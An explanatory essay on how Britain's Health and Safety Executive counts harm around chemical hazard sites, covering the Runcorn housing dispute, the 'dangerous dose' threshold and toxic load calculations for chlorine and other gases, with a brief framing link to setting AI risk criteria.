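# Dangerous dose and injury weighting: two ways to count harm around hazardous sites, and which suits AI risk criteria

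## What has to be decided about land near a hazardous site?

Land use planning around hazardous industry means deciding what people may build near chemical works, fuel depots and gas pipelines. A major hazard site is an installation or pipeline that holds enough toxic, flammable or explosive material to harm people beyond its boundary, and many in Britain are close to towns. A developer may want to build houses, or a council may want to build a school, a few hundred metres from a chlorine store. The local planning authority, usually the council, decides whether to allow it, but must first take advice from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE bases that advice largely on a calculation of how likely an accident is to harm the people who would live or work there.

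Someone has to decide what counts as harm before doing the calculation. A chlorine release usually injures far more people than it kills, so the obvious measure, deaths, would miss most of the people harmed. Anyone setting a limit on the harm that an AI system may cause faces the same choice.

SOG Ltd recently applied to build up to 545 homes on a business park in Runcorn, Cheshire, close to a chemical plant that has operated since 1833. HSE advised the council against the plan in "the most possible strongest terms", according to the BBC's *HSE warns over building homes near chemical plant*. Council officers worried that strictly following HSE's advice would permanently rule out new housing in West Runcorn and lead to decline. The developer replied that HSE's data were 30 years out of date and that its own specialists had found no risk from a chlorine leak. Closing the plant would not be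 simple either, because INEOS Inovyn, one of the companies that run it, says Runcorn supplies about 98% of the chlorine used to treat drinking water.

The council approved the homes anyway, and ministers then took over the decision, as the BBC's *Public inquiry into homes near chemical plant plan* describes. After an inquiry, the government refused permission on 9 March 2026. In its decision letter, the housing ministry, MHCLG (2026), gave substantial weight to the new housing and to the economic benefits, and "very substantial weight" to the danger. It did so even though it agreed with the planning inspector that the figures from all sides, including HSE's, had serious limitations. It also accepted that the zones HSE had drawn around the complex were "discredited".

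### How Britain came to ask

In 1967 the Factory Inspectorate, a forerunner of HSE, first drew attention to the disaster potential of large chemical installations, according to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of societal risk* (2008). The board investigated the 2005 explosions at the Buncefield oil depot. In 1972 a government circular told planning authorities to consult the inspectorate before allowing a new installation of this kind or other development near an existing one.

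The arrangement became more important two years later, after an accident at the Nypro works at Flixborough, in Humberside. In March 1974 staff found a crack in one of a row of reactors that held cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. They removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a bypass pipe, without making a drawing of it or pressure-testing it. On 1 June the pipe ruptured, and a cloud of vapour escaped and caught fire. The explosion killed 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* records 36 more people injured on the site and 53 reported injuries outside it.

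The toll could easily have been worse on a weekday, when people would have been in the main office block. The official inquiry also called the siting of the works fortunate, since there would have been many more deaths and serious injuries in a densely populated area. An MP quoted that finding to the House of Commons in May 1975 and complained that successive governments had allowed several such hazards to accumulate in an area like that at Canvey Island, on the Thames estuary (Hansard, 1975).

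After Flixborough, the Health and Safety Commission set up the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. Its experts accepted that nobody could clear all the land around every site, so they aimed to reduce the number of people at risk where possible and to avoid any large growth in population near an existing installation. They also endorsed the rule that existing houses close to a plant do not justify building more houses farther back. According to HSE's *About land use planning*, the committee's principles still govern HSE's policy. The same page explains that separation is hard because factories, homes and schools grew up side by side, often because the factory was the reason for the town, and because the empty land left on a small, crowded island tends to be too remote for industry or too valuable as landscape. The European Union later put similar duties into its Seveso directives, named after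 a 1976 accident in Italy.

### Who advises and who decides

HSE tells the planning authority that it either "advises against" permission or "does not advise against" it. It bases this advice on what the developer wants to build and which of three zones around the site the land is in.

HSE describes its role as advising on safety, while the authority weighs that advice against local needs and benefits. HSE cannot refuse an application. In 1999 a court held that councils should give great weight to the view of a body such as HSE on technical matters, though they are free to depart from it. An authority that intends to approve a scheme against HSE's advice must say so beforehand. In England and Wales, HSE can then ask the minister to "call in" the application and decide it centrally, but it does this only in cases of exceptional concern. In Scotland, the authority must notify ministers itself.

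The work is divided this way because HSE can estimate what a burst tank would do to a housing estate but has no special knowledge of how badly the district needs the houses. In 2008 the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board found a great deal wrong with the system, but it thought this division was sound.

### Hazard, risk and chances per million

To safety engineers, a hazard is a situation that could cause harm, however unlikely. A tank of liquefied chlorine is a hazard even if it never leaks. Risk is the likelihood that the harm will happen, and residual risk is what remains after the operator has taken every reasonably practicable precaution, as the law requires. Planning advice deals only with residual risk, because HSE presumes that the operator obeys the law. Distance protects people from the accidents that still happen despite these precautions.

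Individual risk is the yearly chance that a person at a given place suffers a stated harm. The person is hypothetical and typical, such as an ordinary resident of a house there. Because the chances are small, HSE expresses them in chances per million per year (cpm). A risk of 10 cpm is 1 in 100,000 each year, or about 1 in 2,000 over 50 years.

Individual risk at a location stays the same whether ten people live there or ten thousand, so assessors also estimate societal risk, the likelihood of accidents that harm many people at once. *A Basic Approach for the Analysis of Risks from Major Toxic Hazards*, a mid-1980s paper by two HSE specialists, Pape and Nussey, gives the example of a large shopping development. Each shopper spends so little time there that the individual risk is very low, yet any accident during opening hours could affect a crowd that is hard to move. Assessors usually show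 societal risk as an FN curve, which plots the frequency F of accidents that harm N or more people. A single total would hide the difference between one accident with 100 deaths and 100 accidents with one death each, which the public does not regard as the same.

Deciding whether the risk these figures describe should be tolerated requires a tolerance criterion, a rule that sets how likely a given harm may be before the authorities refuse or restrict the activity. HSE traces the use of "tolerable" for industrial risks to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose inspector recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. Under one of the rules that followed, HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major hazard site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. HSE derived this limit from the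 risk that society had been prepared to accept at Canvey Island, with an allowance for later improvements in technology.

That rule counts deaths, a choice that is easy to overlook. An assessment's harm criterion is the kind and degree of harm whose likelihood the assessment calculates, and a limit has no meaning without one. A limit of one in a million on the chance of dying is much laxer than the same limit on the chance of needing hospital treatment.

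### One accident, many degrees of harm

On 6 January 2005 a freight train derailed in Graniteville, South Carolina, and one tank car released about 54 tonnes of chlorine. Nine people died. Hospitals admitted 71 others, of whom 23 needed mechanical ventilation and 48 went into acute care, according to *The Immediate Pulmonary Disease Pattern following Exposure to High Concentrations of Chlorine*. Emergency departments treated at least 529 more and sent them home. The known casualties came to 1,384, and over 5,000 residents had to leave the area. *Temporal Trends in Cardiovascular Hospital Discharges Following a Mass Chlorine Exposure Event* gives somewhat different counts, with 72 hospital admissions and more than 840 emergency and outpatient visits.

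Some of the harm showed only later. Clark, Chanda and colleagues (2013), in *Respiratory symptoms and lung function 8–10 months after community exposure to chlorine*, report on a health screening of people who had been within a mile of the derailment. Of the 220 who gave usable breathing tests, 147 had abnormal results, including 65 who had reported no lasting breathing trouble. Participants had volunteered through a telephone hotline, and some already had lung disease, so the two-thirds with abnormal results can't be taken as the rate for the whole town. Still, counts of deaths and hospital admissions leave out nearly all of this harm.

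An assessor who wants to draw a line around a chlorine tank has to reduce that whole spread to one quantity at each point on the map. Pape and Nussey did this for an imaginary chlorine plant near some houses. They listed the ways it could leak, from a burst vessel to a failed gasket, with a frequency for each. They then estimated how far the gas would drift in different weather, how much would seep indoors, and what dose people would receive. To turn the resulting list of doses and likelihoods into a risk figure, they had to decide which doses mattered. They chose a published criterion labelled "fatal", although they note that a dose at that level may not always kill, and added up the likelihood of every release that would reach it.

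Pape and Nussey then changed the criterion but kept the plant, the weather and the houses the same. When they used a much higher dose as the cut-off, one that might suit healthy people, the distance at which the risk fell to a fixed level shrank from 750 metres to 300. They assumed that the wind was equally likely to blow from any direction, so the boundary was a circle, and the area inside it shrank to about a sixth of its earlier size. A house 500 metres from the tank would fall inside the first circle but outside the second. They attributed the gap to a difference of approach, which they saw as more fundamental than uncertainty about the right value of one criterion.

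MHCLG raised the same point at Runcorn, where it listed the lack of a full risk assessment, including one made explicitly "against Dangerous Dose rather than death", among the gaps in the developer's evidence.

A fixed cut-off treats everyone above it as harmed and everyone below it as safe, which is a simplification, because people differ in how much gas or heat they can stand. The usual refinement is a probit, an equation that converts a dose into the share of a population that suffers a stated harm. In its common form it reads

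*Y* = *a* + *b* ln(dose),

where *a* and *b* are constants that specialists fit separately for each substance and each kind of harm. The result *Y* is a position on a scale and not a percentage. A value of 5 means that the dose affects 50% of people, and 2.67 means 1%. The scale comes from the bell curve of the normal distribution, with 5 at its centre and one standard deviation to each unit, so equal steps in *Y* do not mean equal steps in the share affected. If *b* were 2, for instance, doubling a dose that affects half the population would raise *Y* to about 6.4 and the share to about 92%.

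Assessors still have to choose which harm to measure, since they can write one probit for death and another for serious injury, and the equations don't determine which to use. There are four main options. The first is to count only the risk of death. The second, used by HSE, is a single threshold covering both death and serious injury, the "dangerous dose", an exposure that would seriously injure some people and kill about 1%. The third is to count each injury as a fixed fraction of a death and add the results into one total. The fourth is to keep separate thresholds, say one for injury and one for death, each with its own limit.

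## What is a dangerous dose, and why did HSE prefer it to the risk of death?

HSE defined the dangerous dose in a 1989 discussion document, *Risk criteria for land-use planning in the vicinity of major industrial hazards*. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board reprinted the passage in an annex to its 2008 report. A dose of toxic gas, heat or blast pressure is dangerous if almost everyone who receives it would suffer severe distress, a substantial fraction would need medical attention, some would have serious injuries that require prolonged treatment, and any highly susceptible people might die. HSE suggested the word "dangerous" because such a dose could kill but would not necessarily do so.

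The four effects apply across a crowd in which everyone receives the same dose. One person may go home with sore eyes and another may spend weeks in hospital, but both have had a dangerous dose.

Only harm to people counts. Damage to a building matters if it would hurt someone, and HSE left harm to the environment out altogether.

### How the wording changed

Two HSE web pages now give different descriptions of the dangerous dose. *Assessment of the Dangerous Toxic Load (DTL) for Specified Level of Toxicity*, which covers only toxic substances, calls it the Specified Level of Toxicity (SLOT) and keeps almost exactly to the 1989 wording. HSE words all four effects differently on its planning methodology page, last revised in April 2025.

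| Effect | 1989 document | HSE page on toxicity | HSE page on methodology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe distress | almost everyone | almost everyone | everyone |
| Medical attention | a substantial fraction | a substantial fraction | a substantial number |
| Serious injury | some, with prolonged treatment | some, with prolonged treatment | some need hospital treatment |
| Death | any highly susceptible people might die | highly susceptible people may die | about 1% die |

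The version with the percentage is at least 25 years old. Carter, Hirst and colleagues gave nearly the same list in *Numerical Risk Assessment and Land Use Planning* (2001). They were HSE staff, but they noted that nothing in the paper was a statement of HSE policy.

The line about deaths changed most. The 1989 wording allowed for no deaths at all, since there might be no highly susceptible people present, and any who were present might survive. It would therefore be consistent with 1,000 healthy workers receiving a dangerous dose and all surviving, whereas under the newer wording about ten of them would be expected to die.

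A number is more useful to a toxicologist, who can look for the dose that kills 1% but not for one that "might" kill. It also lets people convert roughly between the dangerous dose and the risk of death. But the newer wording leaves out who is likely to die. The 1989 version tied deaths to susceptibility, so a reader would expect more of them in a nursing home than on a factory floor. A flat 1% fits a general population and would probably be too low for the nursing home. HSE allows for this separately by giving stricter advice about buildings for vulnerable people.

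The wording on injury became vaguer. Prolonged treatment for a serious injury is a fairly demanding description, but hospital treatment also covers a single night under observation.

The 1% figure probably came from the toxicologists' working method. HSE explains on its toxicity page that the four effects correspond to conditions on the verge of causing a low percentage of deaths, so it takes the conditions that kill about 1% of animals as representative. Here HSE uses the 1% to estimate which dose fits the description of a dangerous dose, but on the methodology page it includes the 1% in the description itself.

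### The 1989 case against counting deaths

In 1989, HSE raised two problems with the common assumption that a risk criterion for major hazards should be about the likelihood of death. It acknowledged that a yearly chance of death seems straightforward and is easy to compare with other risks in life. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board points out that road safety reports are based on annual counts of deaths.

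One reason was that society cares about serious injury and other damage as well as death. HSE stated this in a single line, but accidents like the one at Graniteville support it.

The other problem was technical, and HSE spent most of its argument on it. If a cross-section of the population breathed in a dangerous cloud of chlorine, some people would be worse affected than others, and some might die. Those who died might have had an illness or weakness that made them vulnerable, or they might have been standing in a pocket of concentrated gas. Nobody can identify these people in advance or predict how a particular person will react to chlorine, so HSE concluded that nobody can calculate a particular person's risk of death.

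An assessor might try to avoid this problem by assuming average susceptibility and an average gas concentration, but the average may describe nobody. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dose would kill half of all people with severe lung disease and one in 500 of everyone else. In a group of 100 people, two of whom have severe lung disease, the average chance of dying is about 1.2%. That is six times the actual chance for 98 of them and about a fortieth of the chance for the other two. HSE doubted that such an average had any real meaning.

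The assessor could instead calculate the risk to the most vulnerable person, which would give an upper bound on everyone else's. HSE objected that susceptibility has no obvious limit. People with severe breathing problems may be extremely sensitive to chlorine, and however frail a person the assessor imagines, someone living nearby may be frailer.

Because a resident's risk of death depends on their lungs as well as the gas, HSE instead calculated the likelihood that the gas at the house would reach a stated dose. An assessor can estimate this from the leak, the weather, the distance and how quickly outside air gets indoors, without knowing anything about the resident's health. Toxicologists account for susceptibility when they decide which dose is dangerous, and that dose then applies at every site. HSE claimed only that this approach avoided "some of these problems".

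HSE proposed to state this risk for a "typical user of the development". For housing, Carter and colleagues explain, this means a resident who spends all of their time in or near the home. People's habits vary, as their lungs do, but habits are easier to allow for because there is a worst case to assume, which is being at home 24 hours a day.

### Does the threshold avoid the problem?

HSE has to find the dose of each toxic substance that would have the four effects. Records of human accidents seldom help, because they usually omit the concentration of the gas and the length of exposure. HSE therefore relies heavily on animal experiments and looks for the dose that kills about 1% of the animals. HSE adopted the threshold partly to avoid estimating deaths, but setting it for a toxic gas still requires such an estimate.

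It is also hard to estimate. According to HSE, observing a death rate of 1% directly requires a group of at least 100 animals, while routine tests use groups of five or ten. Withers and Lees, in *The Assessment of Major Hazards*, took data from an experiment in which dogs breathed chlorine for 30 minutes and calculated how precisely it fixed the concentration for each death rate. The margin of error was smallest at 50% deaths, larger at 10% and 90%, and very wide at 1% and 99%. They also distinguish between estimating how many people a release would kill in total and finding the distance at which a low percentage, typically 1% to 10%, would die. The distance is harder to estimate, and HSE needs a distance to draw a zone on a map.

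An error in estimating how much individuals vary can move the threshold a long way without changing the middle of the range. Withers and Lees put the chlorine concentration that kills 90% at about four times the one that kills 10%. If the bell curve behind the probit scale holds at low concentrations, the concentration that kills 1% is then the 50% figure divided by 3.5. If the true ratio were eight instead of four, the 50% figure could stay the same, but the divisor would be 6.6, and the 1% figure would fall to about half its previous value.

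The frailest people are a problem here too, because a 1% death rate is an average that depends on how many highly susceptible members the population has. A group of ten laboratory rats is unlikely to include the counterpart of a person with severe lung disease. HSE compares the available species and normally uses data from the most sensitive one, which adds some caution but doesn't account for differences in sensitivity between individuals.

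So the threshold mostly moves the difficulty from site assessors to toxicologists. This still helps, because toxicologists can deal with it once for each substance, using a published method, and every site then uses the same threshold for that substance. Otherwise each assessor would have to make new assumptions about the neighbours' health. An assessor can also reasonably say that "gas at this house could reach a level that kills about 1% of people", because that claim is about the gas and people in general and requires no knowledge of the person who lives there.

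HSE is right that the average risk of death may not be any actual resident's risk, but the average could still be a good basis for deciding where to put houses. A planning authority doesn't know who will live in unbuilt houses, so it has little use for a particular person's risk and could sensibly use the chance that someone picked at random from the population would die. HSE acknowledged in 1989 that probits can estimate the share of a population that a given exposure affects, though with uncertainties of their own. By 2008 the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board thought that many of the reasons for using the dangerous dose no longer applied.

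The point about serious injury still holds, because it doesn't depend on how well anyone can predict deaths. But it is a reason to count injuries in some way, and a single threshold is just one way to do that.

In HSE's defence, the "risk of death" is less exact than it sounds. The Board warns that some assessors base it on the dose that gives a 1% chance of death and others on the dose that gives 50%. An assessor who counts everyone above the 1% dose as a fatality will get much the same figure as HSE, but will call it a risk of death. HSE's own specialists had done something similar before 1989. Pape and Nussey expected everyone who survived their "fatal" dose to need hospital treatment, which makes that dose fairly close to a dangerous dose.

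### Why the description is so loose

"Some" and "a substantial fraction" are vague terms for a regulator to use. On its toxicity page, HSE says the criteria are broad because people's responses to a major accident would vary considerably, a toxic cloud may have pockets of high and low concentration, and the data are usually too poor to predict the exact effects of each dose. This defence is reasonable, because a criterion that required, for example, lung damage in exactly 12% of people would need evidence that hardly exists for any industrial chemical.

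The 1% on the methodology page fits badly with that reasoning. It often comes from a rule of thumb, though readers may take it for a measurement. When the data are too limited for a better method, HSE takes a quarter of the concentration that kills half the test animals.

The threshold also doesn't account for uneven gas concentrations. One neighbour could receive a dose above the threshold while another in the same street receives one below it, and the calculation will usually miss the difference. Pape and Nussey, for example, assumed that the concentration at any one place stayed constant while the cloud passed. A loose description of the harm makes this error easier to excuse, since nobody expects "a substantial fraction" to be exact, but doesn't remove it.

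HSE also values the four effects because non-scientists can understand them fairly easily. Councillors voting on a housing scheme can picture a street where nearly everyone is in distress and some people are badly hurt, but they would get much less from a figure for gas concentration and exposure time. This seems right. The four effects also have an advantage over a bare probability of death, because they describe what the survivors would go through.

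The advantage depends on people hearing the same description, though, and HSE staff have not always given the same one:

- Kemball, McNally and Milne (2008), in *The Economics of Land Use Planning*, define a dangerous dose as one that causes "significant illness or injury". They were economists at HSE, writing in their own names, and they warn that it is not a medically defined term. Their definition leaves out death.
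- In guidance for offshore oil and gas installations, HSE's *Indicative human vulnerability to the hazardous agents present offshore*, the dose that is lethal to 1% stands for a death rate of 1% to 5%, with half of the people in hospital and severe distress for the rest. Among 1,000 people, that would mean 10 to 50 deaths and 500 hospital cases.

The offshore guidance has a different purpose, and these differences in wording don't necessarily change the boundaries on a planning map, because the toxicologists work from animal deaths rather than the written definitions. But a councillor who had read only the economists' version would picture a much milder accident than an engineer who had read only the offshore one.

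### "Or worse"

HSE calculates the yearly chance that a typical resident receives "a dangerous dose or worse". The words "or worse" are essential because a dangerous dose is a single point on a scale, and hardly anyone would receive exactly that amount. People closer to a burst tank would receive far more.

HSE counts every exposure at or above the line, and counts them all equally. Suppose that accident *i* has a yearly chance *f*ᵢ and would deliver a dose *D*ᵢ at a particular house, and call the dangerous dose *D*\*. HSE's risk is then

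*R* = the sum of *f*ᵢ over all accidents for which *D*ᵢ ≥ *D*\*.

To calculate a risk of death, the assessor would multiply each *f*ᵢ by the share of people the dose *D*ᵢ would kill, then add the results for all accidents.

In another invented example, three possible accidents could reach a house. The first has a chance of 6 cpm and would deliver exactly the dangerous dose, killing 1% of the people there. The second, at 3 cpm, would kill half of them, and the third, at 1 cpm, would kill almost all. HSE's risk is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 cpm, while the risk of death is 0.06 + 1.5 + 1, or about 2.6 cpm. HSE's figure would still be 10 cpm if all three accidents only just reached the threshold or if all three were certain to kill, but the risk of death would be 0.1 cpm in the first case and 10 cpm in the second.

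Doses below the line count for nothing, even if they fall only slightly short and would put a good many people in hospital.

Pape and Nussey acknowledged this feature in the 1980s. They described their estimate for accidents affecting many people as a risk of casualties, of whom a fraction would be killed, and noted that in many cases the dose would exceed the criterion. HSE chose to treat all doses above the criterion alike instead of grading them by severity. It aimed to keep new housing away from any dose that could seriously injure some of the people who received it, whether that dose would kill one person in a hundred or all of them.

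## How is the threshold calculated for a toxic gas?

To draw a line around a chlorine tank, HSE has to turn "severe distress" and a few deaths into a number that an assessor can calculate. A concentration alone won't do. People can survive a few minutes in chlorine that would kill many of them over an hour, and a cloud may blow past a house in minutes or, in some weather, stay for hours. HSE therefore uses the toxic load, which combines concentration and time:

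toxic load = *c*ⁿ × *t*

Here *c* is the concentration in parts per million of air (ppm), *t* is the exposure time in minutes, and *n* is a power that differs between substances. Doubling the concentration has the same effect as doubling the time if *n* is 1, or quadrupling it if *n* is 2.

HSE publishes two loads for most of the substances it has assessed. The SLOT load is the dangerous dose, taken as the load that kills about 1% of the people who receive it. The SLOD (Significant Likelihood of Death) load is expected to kill half of the people who receive it. Its main use is estimating how many people an accident would kill.

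### From animal tests to a toxic load

Fairhurst and Turner described the method in full in *Toxicological assessments in relation to major hazards* (1993), and HSE summarises it on its toxicity page. A toxicologist starts with experiments in which animals breathed the substance once, for up to four hours. Most such experiments aim to find the LC50, the concentration that kills half of the animals in a set time. The toxicologist then works through four steps:

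1. Take the data from the most sensitive species, unless there are good grounds for thinking it a poor guide.
2. Find the concentration that killed about 1% of the animals, by fitting a probit or by judgement. If the data are too thin for either, divide the LC50 by 4.
3. Find *n* by comparing LC50s for several exposure times, preferably from one study. If nobody has measured these, assume that *n* is 1.
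4. Put the concentration, the time and *n* into the formula. The answer is the SLOT load, and any other combination of concentration and time that gives the same load counts as equally dangerous.

As an invented example, suppose the only good experiment on a substance is a four-hour rat test with an LC50 of 40 ppm. Dividing the LC50 by 4 gives 10 ppm. With *n* at 1, the SLOT load is 10 ppm × 240 min = 2,400 ppm·min, and the threshold for a ten-minute exposure is 240 ppm.

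The weak point in this example is the assumed value of *n*. If the true value were 2, the ten-minute threshold would be 49 ppm, and an assessor who used the default would ignore a cloud at 200 ppm, well within the dangerous range. (For exposures longer than the test, the default would overstate the danger instead.) This could easily happen, because Withers and Lees cite experiments that put *n* at about 2 for many irritant gases, which attack the airways and lungs. HSE lists its frequent use of the default as a limitation of the method.

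Some substances have no inhalation tests. HSE may then use data from a chemically related substance, or substitute a substance with similar physical properties, usually one of the most poisonous it has already assessed.

### Chlorine and methyl isocyanate

For chlorine, HSE gives *n* as 2, the SLOT load as 1.08 × 10⁵ ppm²·min and the SLOD load as 4.84 × 10⁵ ppm²·min. The units contain a squared term because the formula squares the concentration. To find the threshold for a 30-minute exposure, divide the SLOT load by 30 and take the square root:

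*c* = √(108,000 ÷ 30) = √3,600 = 60 ppm.

The same calculation with the SLOD load gives 127 ppm. For methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked in Bhopal, India, in 1984, *n* is 1, the SLOT load is 750 ppm·min and the SLOD load is 1,680 ppm·min. No square root is needed, so the 30-minute threshold is 750 ÷ 30 = 25 ppm.

| Exposure | Chlorine, 1% deaths | Chlorine, 50% deaths | Methyl isocyanate, 1% deaths | Methyl isocyanate, 50% deaths |
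|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 147 ppm | 311 ppm | 150 ppm | 336 ppm |
| 10 minutes | 104 ppm | 220 ppm | 75 ppm | 168 ppm |
| 30 minutes | 60 ppm | 127 ppm | 25 ppm | 56 ppm |
| 2 hours | 30 ppm | 64 ppm | 6 ppm | 14 ppm |

Chlorine and methyl isocyanate are about equally dangerous over five minutes, but over two hours methyl isocyanate reaches the threshold at about a fifth of the concentration needed for chlorine. Any ranking of gases by toxicity therefore depends on how long people breathe them.

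Squaring the concentration also makes short bursts of chlorine more important. Someone who breathes 120 ppm for 15 minutes and then clean air for 15 minutes has the same average exposure as someone who breathes 60 ppm for the whole half hour, but receives twice the toxic load. An assessor who averages out the peaks in a chlorine cloud will therefore underestimate the dose, although the average is good enough for methyl isocyanate.

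Researchers have disagreed about *n* even for chlorine, which they have studied far more than most gases. Withers and Lees estimated it as 2, while others had used 2.75. The difference seems to matter less than one might expect. Pape and Nussey changed the slope of their "fatal" criterion to one similar to those in other researchers' probits, but kept the criterion fixed at 100 ppm for 10 minutes. The calculated risks hardly changed, because the fixed point was close to the exposure times that mattered. Its concentration was also very close to HSE's present ten-minute threshold of 104 ppm.

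### How far is it from 1% deaths to 50%?

A dose only slightly above the threshold may be much deadlier for some substances than for others. The SLOD load is about 4.5 times the SLOT load for chlorine, but only 1.25 times for epichlorohydrin, a liquid used to make resins. According to HSE's figures, a load of epichlorohydrin a quarter above the dangerous dose would kill half of the people exposed instead of one in a hundred.

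The formula raises the concentration to the power *n*, so the ratio of loads can mislead about how much stronger the gas must be. For the same exposure time, that factor is the *n*th root of the ratio.

| Substance | *n* | SLOD load ÷ SLOT load | Same ratio as a concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epichlorohydrin | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Ammonia | 2 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Chlorine | 2 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Carbon dioxide | 8 | 10 | 1.3 |
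| Arsine | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Dimethylaminosulphonyl chloride | 3 | 64 | 4 |

Raising the concentration of carbon dioxide by a third takes the expected deaths from 1% to 50%, whereas the concentration of chlorine has to double to do the same. Carbon dioxide therefore leaves less margin than chlorine, although comparing their toxic loads suggests the opposite.

HSE's risk figure doesn't reflect these differences because it counts every dose above the threshold equally. At doses about 1.5 times the threshold, residents near an epichlorohydrin plant would be much more likely to die than residents near a chlorine plant with the same risk figure.

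Many of the ratios, however, are weak evidence about the substance. In most rows of HSE's table, the SLOD load is 4 times the SLOT load, allowing for rounding, which is the ratio the default division by 4 produces when *n* is 1. The default produces a ratio of 4² = 16 when *n* is 2, as for arsine, and 4³ = 64 when *n* is 3. Arsine's wide gap therefore probably results from missing data, so it isn't good evidence that people vary unusually in their response to arsine.

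Dividing by the default of 4 would have put chlorine's 30-minute threshold at about 32 ppm (127 ÷ 4) instead of 60. If HSE's present figures are right, that would have been too strict by a factor of nearly two. For a substance with a wider spread between sensitive and hardy individuals, dividing by 4 would not be strict enough.

The table may also contain errors. Its entry for sodium methoxide has the same SLOT load as methanol, which HSE recommends as a substitute, but a SLOD load ten times larger, which is almost certainly a mistake. Nicotine's SLOD load is about 183 times its SLOT load, a ratio worth checking before relying on it.

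### A second model for chlorine

Withers and Lees produced their own probit for the share of people that chlorine would kill, and Ireland's Health & Safety Authority (2010) uses it as an example in its land use planning policy:

*Y* = −8.29 + 0.92 ln(*c*²*t*).

Since *n* is also 2 here, HSE's loads can go directly into the equation. At the SLOT load, ln(108,000) is 11.59, so *Y* is about 2.37, which means 0.4% deaths, compared with the 1% or so that HSE expects. At the SLOD load, *Y* is about 3.75, which means 11% deaths, compared with HSE's 50%.

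For a half-hour exposure, HSE's figure for 1% deaths is 60 ppm and the probit's is 71 ppm, a difference of less than a fifth. The estimates for 50% deaths vary more, by a factor of about three. HSE's figure is 127 ppm, the probit's is 250 ppm, and the high cut-off that Pape and Nussey tried, which they thought might kill half of a group of healthy people, was 400 ppm.

This is odd, because animal experiments fix the middle of the range much better than the ends. The models probably disagree there because they serve different purposes. HSE normally relies on the most sensitive species and wants a figure for the general population. Withers and Lees wanted a realistic estimate instead of a cautious one, and this probit is for a "regular" population, which excludes especially vulnerable people. Their curve is also less steep than a curve drawn through HSE's two points, so the two curves converge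 as the dose falls. The close match at 1% may be partly luck, and it doesn't prove that 60 ppm would kill one person in a hundred.

Still, the pattern favours a threshold. For chlorine, at least, a threshold lets HSE avoid the part of the calculation where these two models disagree most. HSE's risk figure doesn't depend on whether 127 ppm kills 11% of people or 50%. An assessor who calculates the risk of death has to choose a curve, and that choice could change the contribution of a large release more than fourfold.

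### Can animals stand in for people?

The limitations HSE lists include the difficulty of applying animal results to humans, the lack of relevant data, the poor or unknown quality of some experiments, the default value of *n*, and doubts about whether the formula holds for every substance. HSE still thinks the approach is "probably the best that can be achieved" with present knowledge, and values having one consistent and transparent method.

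Withers and Lees called the toxic load approach rather mechanistic and wanted models of what a gas does inside the lungs. For example, HSE's formula has no term for breathing rate, which varies with species and activity. For its weight, a resting mouse takes in about 13 times as much air per minute as a resting person. A person breathes about 7 litres a minute when sitting and 43 at a slow run, so somebody running from a cloud may inhale six times as much gas as somebody sitting in it.

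One decision about animal data can greatly change the lethal concentration calculated for a gas. *The Use of Probit Functions for Toxic Substances in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Imbrechts, 2019) compared new probits from Flanders and the Netherlands that drew on largely the same rat and mouse experiments. For hydrogen chloride, the concentration that would kill half of people in 30 minutes was 5,198 mg per cubic metre in the Dutch calculation and 2,062 in the Flemish one.

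Most of the difference came from how the two groups interpreted a test on three baboons. The baboons survived 15 minutes at about 15,000 mg per cubic metre, a concentration that killed every rat in a similar test. The Dutch experts concluded that rodent tests overstate the danger to primates, including people, and dropped their usual assumption that humans are three times as sensitive as the test animals. With that assumption, their figure would have been 1,733. The Flemish specialists thought the baboon evidence was too limited and kept their allowance for human sensitivity. HSE's SLOD load for hydrogen chloride is equivalent to roughly 3,800 mg per cubic metre over 30 minutes, which falls between the Dutch and Flemish figures.

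The Flemish position seems safer for planning, since three animals is a very small sample and the neighbours bear the consequences of an error. But choosing it is a judgement about caution as much as about toxicology, and readers can't tell this from the final number.

The Dutch government tried to make such judgements more open. *A revised method for assessing acute inhalation toxicity in quantitative risk analysis* (Hansler, Stam and van Vliet, 2016) describes how an expert panel demanded much better data, documented each new probit and invited comments. In 2010 and 2011 the proposals for hydrogen chloride, hydrogen cyanide and ammonia caused unrest in industry, because plants held these chemicals in large quantities and a new probit could change their calculated risk. Many data sets failed the panel's quality tests, but it used them anyway because those substances would otherwise have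 had no probit. It compensated for the uncertainty, as HSE does more crudely when it divides by 4.

Carbon dioxide may be the hardest case. Because *n* is 8, doubling the concentration multiplies the load by 256. HSE's figures imply that half an hour in air containing 6.9% carbon dioxide would kill 1% of the people exposed, and that 9.2% would kill half of them. Other countries, including the Netherlands, Norway and Belgium, also use these figures, according to *CCSA Heath and Safety Working Group Meeting*, a presentation by HSE policy adviser Jeffrey (2025). She warns that animals respond to carbon dioxide very differently from humans. High and low concentrations may need separate probits, but there isn't enough data to develop them.

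### Shelter indoors

Most people near a site will be inside a building when a cloud arrives, and its walls slow the gas coming in. HSE applies the same threshold to them. Assessors use a model, such as one that Davies and Purdy published in 1986, to find the outdoor concentration that would produce the SLOT load indoors. This concentration is usually higher than the one that would produce the same load outdoors, so the dangerous area is smaller for people inside.

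The protection a building gives depends on its number of air changes per hour, the rate at which outside air replaces the air inside. For calm nights, the Irish Health & Safety Authority typically assumes 2 air changes per hour. If a chlorine cloud surrounds a house with that rate for 30 minutes at a steady concentration, the indoor concentration climbs gradually to 63% of the outdoor level, assuming that the gas mixes evenly indoors and the walls absorb none of it. If the residents go outside as soon as the cloud has passed, the outdoor concentration must reach about 146 ppm to give them a dangerous dose, compared with 60 ppm for someone in the garden.

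If they stay inside with the windows shut, they go on breathing the trapped gas, so about 99 ppm outdoors is enough. The difference is starker for methyl isocyanate because *n* is 1, which means a low concentration for a long time counts as much as a high one for a short time. People who never leave or air the house eventually receive the same load as if they had stood outside.

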